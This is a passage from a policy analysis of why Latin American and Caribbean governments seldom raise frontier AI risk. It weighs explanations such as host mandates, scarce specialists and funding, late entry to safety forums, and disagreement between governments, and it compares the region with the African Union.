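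Expertise also doesn't guarantee that frontier risk becomes a priority. Álvaro Soto, who directs CENIA, advised the 2026 International AI Safety Report. In a foreword to the index, he and Rodrigo Durán call for rigorous checks on AI systems' security and "alignment with human objectives", but they also complain that the region often prioritizes regulatory debates that could hold technology back. None of the index's 11 key findings is about dangerous capabilities.

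The main foreign funder of safety work has given perhaps $800,000 in total, while Soto and colleagues put the region's recent public investment in data centres at nearly $200 million. Science councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico have no identifiable safety programme. Foreign funding can also end quickly. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, effective altruists in the region had to cancel outreach that depended on money linked to it.

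The shortage of specialists and money may cause the lack of political interest or result from it, and the two probably reinforce each other. A ministry without specialists is unlikely to propose an item on frontier testing. But a government that isn't interested won't pay to train specialists, and graduates will choose another field or leave. Respondents in the Graduate Institute's survey chose political priority more often than funding as the main limit, though this result covers all 17 respondents, not just the Latin Americans.

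### Late and partial entry to safety forums

Most of the region's governments weren't at the AI summits at Bletchley Park or in Seoul, and none belongs to the network of safety institutes. Their officials had fewer chances to hear the evidence, meet people who test models and learn the vocabulary. This helps explain why only Brazil, Chile and Mexico have endorsed texts on frontier risk.

Exposure to frontier risk in Seoul was not enough to make Chile and Mexico raise it in Montevideo. In the same month that it signed the Seoul statement, Chile's government sent Congress an AI bill without a threshold for dangerous models.

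The UN Scientific Panel now offers every government a regular summary of the evidence on catastrophic risk. If missing the early summits was a major reason that some states rarely raised frontier risk, those states are likely to begin raising it in regional meetings over the next few years.

### Disagreement between governments

Governments that must agree on a text often drop whatever divides them. This would explain why Chile and Mexico went further in Seoul than in any regional declaration. It would also fit what happened in Bogotá, where CELAC's leaders left out the due diligence and impact assessment that were in the Santa Marta paragraph Argentina had rejected.

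The claim that disagreement between governments removed frontier risk from the regional agenda is conjecture until a draft with such a passage comes to light. There is no public record of a delegation proposing language on frontier models that another refused. The timing also counts against the claim, because ministers left frontier risk out of the Santiago declaration in October 2023, two months before President Milei took office in Argentina. And governments can dissociate themselves from a paragraph without blocking it, as Argentina did at Santa Marta.

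Disagreement better explains the lack of a strong regional institution. The Latin American respondents split almost evenly on whether ECLAC or the trade bloc Mercosur should lead on AI. Interviewees described Mercosur as less advanced than the process that began in Santiago, and doubted that the Organization of American States could enforce rules. One expected no regional coordination on regulation and preferred to leave the subject to the UN. Another thought the lack of a framework could be useful because it left countries flexible.

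### The African Union

Latin America lacks an institution like the African Union, which adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. African leaders met on 17 May 2025 to discuss governing AI across the continent. Ebner and colleagues recommend the Union's work as a model for Latin America. The table combines their account with Chege's remarks at the Brookings webinar about African resources.

| | Latin America and the Caribbean | African Union |
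|---|---|---|
| Institution leading on AI | No agreed leader | The Union itself |
| Main basis of common work | Ethics, inclusion and human rights | Ethics and human rights |
| Frontier developers | None | None |
| Resources for safety research | Few specialists and little local funding | Little computing power and little funding |
| Members in the safety institutes' network, 2025 | None | Kenya |

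A strong institution seems to change how governments speak abroad more than which topics they raise. Ebner and colleagues report that African leaders also start from ethics and human rights, and they describe no commitment on frontier models in the African Union's strategy. Kenya joined the network as an individual state rather than through the Union.

The comparison is weaker on the African side because it draws on fewer expert views there. Several African experts didn't reply to Ebner and colleagues or cancelled their interviews.

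### A deliberate choice

In the paper that Globethics coordinated, civil-society organisations in the region openly chose to put present harms first. They are unlikely to have done so out of ignorance of the technology, because CENIA, which coordinates Latam-GPT, endorsed the paper.

People elsewhere make the same choice, sometimes in harsher terms. At the Brookings webinar, Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori graduate student in Australia, said the AI safety movement had become a "technological theology" that ignored present harms, citing the water and power that data centres use in the Pacific. Australia still belongs to the network of safety institutes, so strong domestic criticism doesn't necessarily keep a government from joining.

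The evidence that Latin American governments weighed frontier risk and set it aside is much weaker. If they had, a reason should appear in a speech, a draft or the minutes of a meeting. The Group of 77 came close to giving one in Geneva when it put development first, but it didn't explain why catastrophic risk should wait. The region's governments also don't always deal with present harms first. They asked for limits on AI in nuclear command before any accident had happened.

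Ministers may also be following public opinion. The region's heavy use of AI shows that many people find it useful, but people can use a chatbot every day and still fear what a more capable one might do. To test this explanation, pollsters would need to ask representative samples in several countries to rank frontier risk against fraud, job losses and discrimination, not just whether AI is good or bad. The samples would need to include people without internet access, whose views could differ.

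### How well the explanations fit

The ranking below follows how well each explanation fits what governments did, not how often people repeat it.

| Rank | Explanation | Support | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hosts' mandates | Strong for the ethics summits, weaker for CELAC and national bills | Ministers leave frontier risk out even after UNESCO or CAF puts it on the agenda |
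| 2 | No frontier developers in the region | Moderate, mainly for the requests for access | A country begins to train frontier models and still ignores their risks |
| 3 | Rights law and the European template | Moderate for national bills | Drafting records show that legislators rejected the EU's model rules for other reasons |
| 4 | Few specialists and little funding | Moderate, but cause and effect are unclear | New national funding for safety research is followed by no change in government proposals |
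| 5 | Late entry to safety forums | Weak, because Chile and Mexico didn't take the subject home | Governments hear from the UN panel for several years and still don't raise it |
| 6 | Disagreement between governments | Conjecture | Drafts show that nobody proposed the subject |
| 7 | A deliberate choice by governments | Conjecture, though well supported for civil society | Officials say that they never considered the question |

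The gap between the first and second causes is the largest in the ranking, and the order of the middle three could easily change. Several causes may also work together. For instance, UNESCO might leave frontier risk off an agenda, and there might be no specialist in any delegation to suggest adding it.

While it chairs the regional working group in 2026–2027, the Dominican Republic could test the first explanation with little effort by adding a session on frontier testing to the next ministerial summit and circulating a draft sentence for the declaration. If ministers accepted the sentence, it was most likely missing before because of the agendas that hosts had set. If they refused, their objections would show whether the obstacle was disagreement or a deliberate choice.
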